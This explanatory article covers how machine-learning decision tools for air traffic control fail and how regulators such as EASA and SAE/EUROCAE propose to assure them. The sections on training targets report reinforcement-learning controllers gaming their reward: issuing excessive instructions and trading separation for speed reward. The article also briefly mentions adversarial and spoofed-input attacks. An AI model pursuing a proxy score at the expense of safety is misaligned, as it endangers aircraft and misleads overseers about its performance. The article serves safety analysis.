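# Reliability and validation of machine-learning decision tools in air traffic control

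## How controllers keep aircraft apart, and where machine learning comes in

Air traffic control prevents collisions and keeps traffic orderly. People still do most of the work. Controllers watch a surveillance display, work out which aircraft are going to come too close to each other, and radio instructions that pilots must follow. They have used software for decades, mostly programs in which engineers wrote out every rule. Developers are now using machine learning to add learned components, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data instead of from written rules. These can forecast where traffic will be, flag aircraft on converging paths and, in research prototypes, recommend what the controller should do about them. It is hard to know when to rely on learned components. A controller may have minutes to judge a recommendation, or much less, and following a wrong one can cause a collision.

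Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is called separation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, publishes the distances in its order to controllers. *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires aircraft en route (away from the busy airspace around airports) to stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally below about 60,000 feet, and 10 miles apart above that. Up to about 23,000 feet, the distance can fall to 3 miles where the surveillance meets stated conditions. *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* sets a vertical distance of 1,000 feet for eligible aircraft between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where most jets cruise. Aircraft need to meet only one of the two minimums, so one jet can pass directly over another that is 1,000 feet below it.

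A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft. Aircraft can lose separation without coming close to colliding. For example, two jets flying 4.9 miles apart at the same altitude have broken the separation rule.

### One controller, one sector

Each controller, or pair of controllers, is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. Suppose a jet at 30,000 feet asks to climb to 36,000, and another jet is due to cross its path at 34,000. The controller sees both on the display and has to predict whether the first will be safely above 34,000 feet when they cross. That depends on the aircraft's weight and how the crew fly the climb, neither of which the display shows. So the controller decides to clear the jet only to 33,000 feet for now, and radios the instruction. The pilot repeats it, which is called the readback, and the controller listens for a wrong number. The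 pilot then resets the autopilot. The controller checks that the jet levels off at 33,000 feet, and clears it higher once the other has passed.

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, draws this as two loosely coupled loops, one on the ground and one in the cockpit. EUROCONTROL (2017) notes that each step has its own preconditions and delays. The controller runs many such loops at once, while agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary.

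Stopping the climb at 33,000 feet is typical of good technique. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe how NATS, the British air traffic company, teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft separated even if no others follow. If the radio fails or the controller's attention goes elsewhere, the jet stays safely below the crossing traffic. A plan that keeps aircraft the same distance apart only if a second instruction goes out on time is worse, but a tool that scores plans by distance alone would rate the two equally.

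### The layers of protection, by the time each one leaves

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, divides the job of keeping aircraft apart into strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010, *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert*). Sorting the work by time divides it slightly more finely.

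Flow management comes first, usually hours ahead. Its staff adjust schedules and routes, often by holding aircraft at the gate, so that no sector of airspace gets more traffic than its controllers can handle. It does not separate individual aircraft from each other. A bad forecast causes delays or an overly busy sector, but someone usually has time to spot the error.

Planning tools typically cover up to about the next twenty minutes. They compare predicted flight paths and list pairs of aircraft that may conflict, so that a controller can change an aircraft's entry height or route before the problem becomes urgent. In the next stage, tactical control, controllers use the loop described above to instruct individual aircraft minutes ahead and keep them separated.

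The short-term conflict alert is a safety net that warns the controller of an imminent loss of separation or collision after normal control has failed to prevent it. Controllers can miss a conflict on the display because people tend to see what they expect to see, so a separate program projects the tracks forward and flashes a warning. EUROCONTROL puts the warning time at up to two minutes. Aveneau and colleagues analysed 180 European incidents in which an alert went off on the ground, in the cockpit or both. On average, the ground alert came 26 seconds before separation was lost en route and 20 seconds before it was lost in approach airspace. Controllers did not react to about 14% of the ground alerts. The sample leans towards serious incidents, so ordinary performance is probably better.

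Earlier warnings would give controllers more time, but they would also flag many aircraft that were never going to lose separation. Air traffic organisations settle this trade-off differently. Some alert only when less than half the required distance would remain, while others want a warning of any infringement. For the cautious setting, Aveneau and colleagues proposed that the alert catch at least 95% of the worst infringements, and they would have accepted alerts in up to 80% of encounters where no separation was going to be lost. At that limit, controllers would have to put up with many false alerts. In their simulations, though, every setting except the most permissive cut the number of infringements by at least a factor of five.

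Airborne collision avoidance is the last layer. The equipment, TCAS, picks up signals from other aircraft's transponders, works independently of the ground and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed. Aveneau and colleagues place it in the final 30 seconds before a collision en route. Pilots took about 5 seconds to respond on average, but in incidents where only the airborne system triggered, they did not respond to about a fifth of its instructions. Pilots must follow an instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and once a pilot reports one, the controller must not try to change the flight path. In a separate set of recordings, a civilian aircraft received an instruction in an unintentional encounter about once every 1,365 flight hours, and most instructions required only a change in the rate of climb or descent.

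### How fast the time goes

Two jets flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. From 32 miles apart, they would meet in two minutes, but they would reach the 5-mile separation minimum after closing 27 miles, which takes 101 seconds.

Suppose the controller first learns of the conflict at 32 miles. Aveneau and colleagues found that, on average, controllers took about 10 seconds after the alert to notice it, decide what to do and issue their first instruction. The radio call and the pilot's response took about another 10 seconds before the aircraft began to manoeuvre. At roughly that pace, the jets are under 27 miles apart after 20 seconds, and about 80 seconds remain.

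A turn takes time to have any effect, which uses up part of the 80 seconds. An airliner at this speed turns at roughly one degree a second in a normal bank, so a 30-degree turn takes about half a minute, and the jet is still flying mostly towards the other one when it finishes. If there is no wind and only one aircraft turns, they pass 5.9 miles apart. Starting the turn 13 seconds later would reduce that to exactly 5 miles. For this manoeuvre, a 100-second conflict therefore gives the controller and pilot about 33 seconds before the turn must start, and ordinary human and radio delays use up 20 of them.

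A climb or descent is quicker than a turn. At 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft takes 30 seconds to change altitude by 1,000 feet, so the manoeuvre could start nearly 40 seconds later than the turn. But in the incidents that Aveneau and colleagues studied, controllers seem to have mostly chosen turns when the two aircraft were at the same altitude.

The outcome is much worse if nobody notices the conflict until an alert gives the average 26 seconds of warning. The jets are 12 miles apart at that point and, with the same delays and the same turn, pass about 0.7 miles from each other. In practice controllers often instruct both aircraft, which helps, but the second instruction came an average of 10 seconds after the first. Any time a controller spends checking a computer's recommendation comes out of this same warning time.

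### What the learned tools do

In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Waller describes machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. Many of the tools use neural networks, which are long formulas with adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes millions of them. To train a network to predict climbs, engineers give it the aircraft type, height, speed and wind from records of past flights, and it predicts each aircraft's height three minutes later. A training program compares the prediction with the actual height and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this over a very large number of examples. Engineers test the network on flights they kept out of the training, because it can score well on examples it has in effect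 memorised. The trained network may predict very well, but no engineer chose the weights, and reading them does not reveal what rule, if any, the network follows.

The main kinds of tool work on quite different time scales, and those with the shortest are the least mature.

| Kind of tool | How far ahead it works | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecasting for flow management | Hours | In operation |
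| Trajectory prediction | Minutes to hours | In operation, mostly using aircraft performance models; learned versions in use at some centres |
| Arrival spacing | Roughly the last half hour of flight | In operation; some tools include models fitted to recorded approaches |
| Conflict detection | Up to about 20 minutes | In operation with written rules; learned versions mainly in research |
| Conflict resolution | Minutes | Research and prototypes |
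| Speech recognition | Seconds | In operation in training simulators; mostly trials in live control |
| Tower cameras | The present moment | Camera-based towers in operation; automatic recognition of aircraft and vehicles is newer and partly on trial |

The FAA's SMART tool, which went into use in 2026, is one of the planning tools. Most of the other tools depend on trajectory prediction. A conflict detector with a poor forecast of an aircraft's climb will miss real conflicts and report false ones, even if the rest of the detector works well.

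Speech recognition and tower cameras support controllers but do not separate aircraft themselves. A speech recogniser can compare a pilot's readback with the instruction and flag a mismatch, and cameras can help tower staff see whether a runway is clear. Waller's list of current uses of machine learning in aviation includes detecting debris and wildlife on runways, managing traffic flow, and detecting and resolving conflicts.

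A learned tool would come closest to doing the controller's job by resolving conflicts. Carvell and colleagues, who work on the British research programme Project Bluebird, wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and that current tools point out possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. This seems a fair description of tools for keeping aircraft separated en route, but some other tools do suggest actions. Arrival managers, for example, have long proposed a landing order and shown how much delay each aircraft should absorb. The closest system Carvell and colleagues found was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that was not yet in operation and that uses hand-built rules of thumb instead of machine learning to find solutions.

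Most of these tools also have a different purpose from the conflict alert. EUROCONTROL says the alert exists only to improve safety, and that planners must ignore it when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can take. Decision-support tools are meant to improve overall performance, which often includes handling more traffic, and they may change how controllers work. If a sector accepts more aircraft because it has such a tool, and the tool fails, the controller is left with more traffic than they would otherwise have agreed to handle.

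### What counts as reliable enough

Reliability is how consistently a tool does its job correctly under stated conditions. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) counts doing the intended job outside specified limits as a failure, as well as not doing it at all. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) similarly distinguishes loss of function, where a service is unexpectedly unavailable, from malfunction, where the service continues but is inaccurate. A believable but wrong prediction is harder for a controller to notice than a blank screen, and learned tools can produce one without any fault in the equipment.

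Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements, and the system, are right for the real task. Suppose a climb predictor must estimate an aircraft's height three minutes ahead to within 500 feet 95% of the time. Engineers can verify this by counting how often its predictions fall within that limit. Validation is harder because someone has to show that 95% is good enough for the sector, and that the larger errors don't all occur when heavy jets are climbing through the busiest crossing point. Assurance is the organised evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The FAA uses "safety assurance" more narrowly, for collecting and analysing data to check that an organisation is meeting its safety goals.

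How much evidence a tool needs depends on what happens when it fails. Aviation regulators identify hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, and grade each one by the worst effect it could credibly have. The FAA has five classes, which are minimal, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Two aircraft passing between 100 and 500 feet apart is major, passing within 100 feet is hazardous, and a mid-air collision that kills someone is catastrophic. The class also depends on the circumstances. Losing the radio guidance for a landing is minimal in clear weather but can be hazardous in cloud close to touchdown.

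EUROCONTROL also used five classes in 2001, but defined them relative to the required separation. If less than half of that separation remained, the incident was major if the crew or controller had the situation under control, and serious if they did not. The jets that passed 0.7 miles apart would have had a major or serious incident on the European scale, but one no higher than minor on the American scale, judged by distance alone.

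Regulators tolerate severe effects less often than mild ones. EUROCONTROL set a maximum rate of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes, or about one in 65 million flight hours of commercial air transport. It postponed setting maximums for the less severe classes until there was enough incident data, and left each country to set its own in the meantime. EUROCONTROL's document shows the reasoning clearly, although European Union regulations have since replaced it in law.

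That limit covers the whole air traffic system, including its people and procedures, so any single tool gets only a share of it. The tool's allowed failure rate is its share divided by the chance that a failure ends in an accident. In an example with invented numbers, a conflict-resolution tool gets 1% of the limit, and one in 1,000 of its wrong recommendations gets past the controller, the conflict alert and the airborne system and causes a collision. The tool may then give a wrong recommendation at most about once in 6.5 million flight hours. If one in 100 gets through instead, the same tool may give a wrong recommendation at most about once in 65 million flight hours.

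## Why learned tools fail in ways that are hard to foresee

To meet such a limit with ordinary software, engineers list what the program must do, write code for each item and test the code against the list. Machine learning makes each step harder because a training program sets the behaviour. A learned component may well make fewer mistakes than the written rules it replaces, but engineers have more trouble predicting which mistakes it will make.

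### No requirement leads to a particular weight

A climb predictor might be required to assume a slower climb for heavy aircraft. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the code that does this and will notice if it is missing. In a neural network, the same effect is spread over thousands of weights that also account for wind, height and aircraft type. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits how far anyone can trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it.

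Code coverage, a standard check on testing, also fails for neural networks. Engineers normally record which parts of a program their tests have run, because an untested branch may hide an error. But every input uses all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A climb predictor could pass this check after being tested on only one jet's climb in calm weather.

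Engineers have to judge the network mainly by running it on many flights and counting the errors, and that count can mislead them.

### A good average can hide bad rare cases

Suppose a climb predictor is wrong by 100 feet on 99% of flights and by 1,500 feet on the other 1%, all of which are flights by heavy jets on hot days. Its average error is 114 feet, which looks excellent, and it would pass a requirement to be within 500 feet 95% of the time.

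Averages cause a different problem when an aircraft could take either of two paths. *FlowATC* (2026), a study of short-term trajectory prediction, gives the example of a flight arriving at San Francisco, which may turn left or continue straight depending on its runway and the other traffic. Position data show neither the runway nor the traffic. If half the recorded flights turned and half went straight, a network that minimises its average squared error will predict a path between the two that no aircraft flies. The *FlowATC* method avoids this mistake by generating many possible paths instead of one.

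A learned tool's average failure rate can be much lower than its failure rate in heavy traffic, when a controller would most want help. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained networks to keep hover-capable aircraft apart in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, by changing speed only. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions in a simulator and a training program adjusts its weights to increase a numerical score, called the reward. The largest network averaged 0.037 near-collisions per run, counting any approach within 500 feet. In one airspace layout, it had none when no more than five aircraft were present at once, but 0.177 per run, nearly five times its overall average, when there were 11 or more.

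*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a study of learned separation for drones, also found that rare collisions remained after training. The study suggests this happens because, in very dense traffic, one drone's manoeuvre can confuse or delay the others' reactions.

### A small change in the input can flip the recommendation

A network that recommends manoeuvres typically gives each option a score and picks the highest. If a left turn scores 0.51 and a right turn 0.49, a slightly different position report can reverse the recommendation. This is often harmless because both turns would work, but it is dangerous when one of them would not. Written rules also have such thresholds, but engineers chose them and can look them up.

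*Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes an attack meant to make a learned conflict-resolution controller less safe by interfering at only a few time steps. An attacker searches for the most harmful change, which ordinary measurement noise would rarely produce.

Zongo and Wei (2026) measured a related weakness in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They simulated about 65 delivery drones per run and used accurate satellite-navigation data to train a network to keep the drones at least 100 metres apart by changing their speeds. With accurate data, drones came closer than 100 metres about twice in 100 runs. Zongo and Wei then added errors like those that jamming or deliberately false signals could cause, always choosing the errors that best hid danger. Errors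 of up to 15 metres in each position coordinate and half a metre per second in speed raised the count to about 19. Errors four times as large raised it to 67.

These are worst-case errors, and 15 metres matters much less to airliners that must stay 5 nautical miles apart. But the result shows how much a network's safety record can depend on the quality of its data. Breaches also did not rise steadily with the size of the error. There were 31 with errors of up to 30 metres and 23 with errors of up to 45 metres, though with only 100 runs each, the drop may be chance.

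### A high confidence score can accompany a wrong answer

The probability that many tools attach to each prediction mostly reflects how similar cases turned out in the training data, though a controller could easily read it as a measure of trustworthiness. Suppose 90% of the recorded arrivals at an airport went straight on, and a network gives new arrivals a 90% chance of doing the same. Then the wind changes, the airport switches runways, and nearly every aircraft turns left. If the network receives only position data, it will keep giving a 90% chance of going straight on and be wrong almost every time.

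The last step of a typical neural network converts its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. It does this for any input, even nonsense, so unfamiliar input does not automatically lower the network's confidence score.

Aziz and Wei provide some indirect evidence that these failures are hard to foresee. They measured how decisive each network was by tracking how evenly it spread its choices between speeding up, slowing down and holding speed. Their small, medium and large networks were about equally decisive by the end of training. In testing, however, the large network averaged 0.037 near-collisions per run, against 0.002 for the small one and 0.001 for the medium one, so this measure would not have identified the least safe network.

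### Traffic in service can differ from traffic in training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was trained and tested on and the data it receives in service. An airspace redesign can cause it overnight, and a line of thunderstorms can cause it by sending arrivals along paths with few precedents in the records. Developers can state the conditions in which a tool is meant to work, called its operational design domain, but they must first identify which conditions are relevant.

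Sometimes only the inputs change, and sometimes the link between inputs and outcomes changes as well. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) reserves the term concept drift for the second case. The collapse in traffic in 2020 probably involved both. There were far fewer flights, and aircraft with empty seats were lighter and could climb faster than the same types had the year before. A predictor trained on 2019 data would tend to underestimate their altitude during climb. There is little evidence of how the events of 2020 affected learned tools. *Deciphering Air Travel Disruptions* (2024), a study of delay prediction, warns that the pandemic's effect on its data could have significantly influenced its models, but it does not measure a drop in accuracy.

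Moving a tool to a new airport raises a similar problem, because many smaller airports have recorded too few flights to train or test a model well. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) describes models trained on landings at Zürich and then adapted with limited data from Dublin. These models generate realistic flight paths for research and do not advise controllers, but developers of an advisory tool would face the same shortage of data.

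The effect of heavier traffic is better documented. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, trained a network to fly one aircraft across a simulated area 400 kilometres wide. The other aircraft held their course and speed, and the network received data on only the three nearest. The number of other aircraft rose from 3 to 36 during training. The researchers then tested the network 1,000 times at each of three traffic levels, with about 24, 36 and 48 other aircraft. They ran the same tests on networks trained by older methods, including the widely used PPO. A loss of separation meant coming within 10 kilometres at the same level, and a near-collision meant coming within 200 metres.

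| Other aircraft | New method: runs with a loss of separation | New method: runs with a near-collision | PPO: runs with a loss of separation | PPO: runs with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 36 (the most in training) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| 48 | 2.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% | 6.4% |

With a third more traffic than in training, the new method went from 3 near-collisions in 1,000 runs to 12. Not all of this increase can be attributed to distribution shift, because denser traffic is also harder. PPO's largest increase came between 24 and 36 aircraft, which was within its training range. Separating the two causes would require a comparison with a network trained on 48 aircraft.

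Results for new airspace layouts are mixed. Aziz and Wei trained their networks on two routes crossing at varying angles, then tested them on three new layouts. With their best network, aircraft spent a combined 30 seconds per run too close together on one new layout and 97 on another, compared with about 1,016 in training conditions. On the third, which had randomly drawn routes, the figure rose to about 1,569 seconds, even though there were at most 10 aircraft instead of 20.

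The network's improvement in two layouts is weaker evidence of good generalisation than it appears, because every aircraft in those layouts had the same target speed, which makes separation easier. Its poor result on random routes is also hard to interpret, because speed changes could not have resolved the conflicts on some of those routes unless every aircraft stopped and hovered.

More varied training seems to help. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of urban air traffic, found that the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar traffic became negligible once a network had trained on 10 to 15 scenarios. This is encouraging for shifts that resemble the variation in the training scenarios, but it is little evidence of how a network would handle a change that nobody thought to simulate.

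### The training target can leave out part of the job

A training program improves only the score its designers gave it. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer two aircraft through an invented sector in Project Bluebird's simulator. They rewarded it for keeping the aircraft near the middle of their routes and getting them to the right exit, but not for giving few instructions, which controllers take for granted.

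The network issued an average of 113 instructions in half an hour of simulated flight, or one every 16 seconds, often turning an aircraft left and then right again. A real controller who did this would fill the radio frequency and exhaust the pilots. When the researchers added a penalty for frequent instructions, the average fell to 14.5. Combining consecutive small turns into single instructions roughly halved that, to 7.2.

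The researchers then added the goal of keeping the two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, and the average number of instructions went back up to 81, although the penalty was still in place. Separation failed in one of 100 test runs. A second network, which could choose from 37 actions instead of 5, issued 126 instructions and lost separation in nine runs. Even with two aircraft at one altitude, adding one missing goal did not settle how the network would balance it against the next.

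The same researchers criticise earlier work for penalising only actual losses of separation, because this does not reward the fail-safe plans that NATS teaches trainees to make. They therefore based their own penalty partly on how close the aircraft would come to each other if the controller gave no further instructions.

A reward can also include everything important but weigh it badly. In Li and colleagues' design, the penalty was one point for a near-collision and half a point for a loss of separation, so two losses of separation counted as much as one near-collision, despite being much milder. PPO ended training with slightly more reward than the new method, yet had over five times as many near-collisions in the densest traffic. Aziz and Wei's largest network stayed closest to its target speeds but had the most near-collisions. They suggest that it may have optimized for the frequent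 speed reward at the expense of safety, though too little training could also explain the result.

### Ordinary software can fail this way too

Software without machine learning can also fail on rare or unforeseen inputs. On 28 August 2023, a single valid flight plan shut down NATS's flight-plan processing system, which contained no learned component. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an independent panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator.

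The flight plan was for Los Angeles to Paris. EUROCONTROL's central system had added waypoints, as it routinely does, before passing the plan on. The NATS software had to find the part of the route in British airspace, so it looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because EUROCONTROL had added them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

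The software now had a flight that left British airspace long before entering it. It treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to avoid passing errors to controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same flight plan and also disconnected itself, so both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 that the system handled at busy times. Flight restrictions lasted about seven hours, and the failure affected over 700,000 people. But controllers' own system already held data for the next four hours of flights, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure. If a tool that recommends turns minutes ahead failed, controllers would not have a four-hour reserve.

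The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans, none with this combination. Both NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that testing could not reasonably have found it. But NATS had specified in writing that the software must handle duplicate waypoint codes, and the manufacturer's programmers had missed that logic when they wrote the code. The panel said it would have expected the companies to test for it.

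### What changes when the failing part is learned

The NATS failure shows that software written by hand, like learned software, can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The fault went unnoticed through a long record of success, and the backup did not help because it had the same flaw. The two kinds of software differ more when engineers try to reproduce, explain and repair a failure.

The NATS fault was easy to reproduce because the bad plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down each time engineers reconnected it. A network with fixed weights also gives the same answer to the same input, but to reproduce a failure, investigators would need the exact weights and a record of everything the tool received, which might include the position of every aircraft nearby. They may also need the original hardware, since Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of subtle differences between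 the computers that train a network and those that run it. If the tool draws random samples, as *FlowATC* does, investigators need the random numbers too.

NATS needed over four hours and the manufacturer's help to explain the fault, but the explanation was complete. Engineers could identify the missing logic, the requirement it should have met and the four conditions that together triggered the failure. A neural network's error can't be traced to a missing line of code in this way. Investigators might find that the training data contained few flights like the one that went wrong, add more, and see whether the error disappears. If it did, they would have evidence for a theory about the cause, but they still would not know which other flights are at risk.

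NATS then installed a filter to stop plans with the same combination of features from reaching the software. Engineers can also filter the inputs to a learned tool if they can describe which ones to block. The alternative is to retrain the network, which changes many weights at once and can make correct answers wrong. A team that retrains a network to fix its forecasts for heavy jets therefore has to retest its forecasts for light jets.

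The NATS software also detected that something was wrong, because an aircraft cannot leave before it arrives. A climb forecast that is 1,500 feet too low contains no such contradiction. Ordinary software can also produce believable errors, but a reviewer is more likely to find the rule that caused them.

### Where existing standards fall short

Aviation's software development standards rely on the kind of written trail that the panel followed. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE examined whether that trail can still be followed when software uses machine learning, and jointly published their findings in April 2021 as AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) covers safety-critical systems on the ground as well as in aircraft, so its concerns apply to air traffic control. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical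 Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* describes the work as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for machine learning.

Bezzecchi and colleagues set out the main gaps:

- **Requirements.** The standards expect engineers to state the intended behaviour in full, but much of a network's behaviour comes from its training examples.
- **Traceability.** Reviewers cannot link each requirement to the weights that fulfil it.
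- **Test coverage.** The usual measures no longer distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one.
- **Robustness.** Engineers struggle to detect unintended behaviour in unusual conditions, or to show that the tool performs acceptably on data unlike its training data.
- **Deployment.** A network may behave differently after engineers move it from the computers that trained it to the equipment that runs it.

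The 2021 analysis concluded that traditional development methods alone do not give adequate confidence in a learned component, but it did not conclude that such confidence is impossible. The same committee went on to draft a standard for developing aeronautical systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026.

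## The view that a disciplined development process can be enough

EASA and the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE think developers can close these gaps with new kinds of evidence. They start from how aviation accepts ordinary software. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA notes that safety assessors treat only hardware as subject to random failure and put no number on the reliability of software. A radar component can wear out on any day, whereas a mistake in a program is there from the moment someone writes it and recurs whenever the same input arrives. So assessors ask how thoroughly the developers looked for mistakes, and whether that was thorough enough for the program's job.

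Airliners have relied on software approved in this way since 1988, when the Airbus A320 brought digital flight controls into passenger service. Like that software, a network with fixed weights does not wear out, and its mistakes are there from the start. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, makes the same comparison, stating that a model in use is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Nobody can find the mistakes by reading the weights, but developers can examine the data, the training and the results. EASA calls the planned, documented steps for doing this "learning assurance".

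### How assurance levels work

Two standards set how much evidence software in ground systems needs. ED-109A, which the American standards body RTCA publishes as DO-278A, has six assurance levels (AL 1 to AL 6), and ED-153 has four software assurance levels (SWAL 1 to SWAL 4). Level 1 is the strictest in both. Under ED-153, assessors choose the level based on both the severity of the worst effect a software failure could have and the likelihood that a failure would lead to it. A conflict detector therefore gets a stricter level if controllers depend on it alone than if they would probably spot the conflict anyway.

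The assurance level (AL) determines what work the developers must do. At AL 3, the tests must run every statement in the code at least once. At AL 1, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. AL 1 software comes with more evidence that its developers searched for faults, but not with a lower measured failure rate.

Both EASA and the committee would keep learned components out of the strictest levels for now. Under the 2024 paper, EASA will at first accept nothing stricter than SWAL 3 or AL 4, because operating experience is limited and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the harder objectives at the top levels. The committee's draft of August 2025 allows one level stricter for ground systems, up to SWAL 2 and AL 3. Unless one of these limits changes, a manufacturer could follow the finished standard for a SWAL 2 tool and EASA would still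 not accept it.

Engineers can often save effort by developing one part of a system to a less strict level if an independent part would catch its failures. EASA does not allow this within a learned component and the ordinary code packaged with it, at least until there is more experience.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA has a separate scale that grades tools by how much authority the person keeps. The last column applies this scale to conflict tools, using invented examples.

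| AI level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The tool gathers or analyses information | Highlights two jets that are likely to lose separation |
| 1B | The tool also supports the choice of action | Lists turns that would resolve the conflict; the controller picks one and radios it |
| 2A | The tool carries out actions, and the person can check every decision | Sends the turn to the cockpit by data link once the controller approves it |
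| 2B | The tool makes some decisions itself, and the person can step in at any time | Resolves simple conflicts while the controller watches |
| 3A | The tool decides and acts, and the person can override it after an alert | Separates all traffic in a sector, with a controller on call |
| 3B | The tool decides and acts with nobody supervising | Separates all traffic with no controller |

Developers must classify a tool by its most advanced function. If they add recommended turns to a conflict detector, the whole system moves from Level 1A to 1B, even if controllers rarely look at them. EASA (2026) also described a Level 0 for information tools that have no direct user and no link to decisions.

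A tool with a low AI level can still be high-risk. A Level 1A detector that misses a conflict can contribute to a collision if the controller has come to depend on it, so it may need a stricter assurance level than a Level 2A tool that performs a trivial task. EASA acknowledges in the same paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### One conflict detector, from first sketch to daily use

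Suppose a company builds a conflict detector for jets above 24,500 feet. For each pair of aircraft, a neural network uses positions, speeds, planned routes and forecast winds to estimate the chance that the pair will lose separation in the next ten minutes if no controller acts. Ordinary code highlights the pair when the estimate passes a threshold.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of each stage. In a 2020 report, which EASA summarised a year later, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended the V into a W. In the added middle section, developers train the network and check it on their own computers, then move it to the operational equipment and check it again.

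The company begins with a concept of operations, which covers who will use the detector, which tasks stay with the controller, in what airspace and weather the detector will work, and how controllers will keep working when it performs badly. EASA also expects a record of how controllers took part in the design and testing. The company classifies the detector as 1A and writes down why.

**Assessing the harm.** Safety assessors list the ways the detector can fail, such as missing a conflict, flagging it too late or flagging one that does not exist. They work out the worst effects and assign an assurance level, in this example SWAL 3, because they judge that the controller and the short-term conflict alert would still catch most misses. They also choose what to measure, including the share of conflicts missed and the number of false alerts per hour, and set limits in the safety assessment that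 the network has to meet.

The company next sets the detector's operational design domain, the conditions it must work in. It might list eight parameters: altitude, speed, aircraft type, climb rate, wind, crossing angle, traffic density and the quality of the surveillance data. Each gets a range, and some ranges depend on others, since a jet's possible speeds change with its altitude. Experts in both air traffic and machine learning review the list. The company must also plan how to detect data outside these ranges and switch to a safe fallback.

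Every later check relies on this list. If the list omits thunderstorms, nobody will check whether the data contain enough of them or whether the network performs well in them. Yet EASA says little about how to draw up the list and expects industry standards to supply the method.

When collecting data, the company writes quality requirements for accuracy, origin, labelling and coverage. It must be able to trace each training example back to the original surveillance record and reproduce every change made since.

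Traffic records are difficult to use for training a conflict detector because controllers prevented nearly all the conflicts. When two jets were heading towards each other, the records usually show one of them turning before they lost separation. To label that pair as a conflict, the company has to remove the turn and calculate where the jet would have gone. The network then learns from the calculation's assumptions as well as from real traffic, and a test on data labelled in the same way will not expose a wrong assumption. EASA asks developers to pay special attention to checking labels, which in this case would mean checking the calculation.

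Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the validation set to compare versions of the network, and the test set for the final test. Despite its name, the validation set has little to do with checking that the requirements are right. For safety-related tools, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other two. A careful company would go further and put all the data from any one day in the same set, because two pairs of jets recorded in the same minute have the same weather and may have an aircraft in common.

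Before training starts, the company documents the type of network, the score that training will improve, and how that score relates to the safety measures. Documenting that relationship is a direct check for badly weighted rewards like those that led some research networks to trade separation for speed. After training, the company keeps the records and shows that repeating the process gives a similar network. It then freezes the weights, because EASA does not accept tools that keep learning in service.

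The company runs the trained network on the test set and compares the results with the limits in the safety assessment. It adds small errors like those of real surveillance equipment to the inputs and checks whether the answers stay stable. It also tries rare combinations of inputs, data from outside the operational design domain and inputs chosen to cause mistakes. The evidence is the test reports and an analysis showing that the tests covered every requirement.

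If the company changes the network in response to a poor test result, the test set may no longer be independent, because its results have influenced the design. EASA warns that the company may then need a new test set, including new examples of rare cases.

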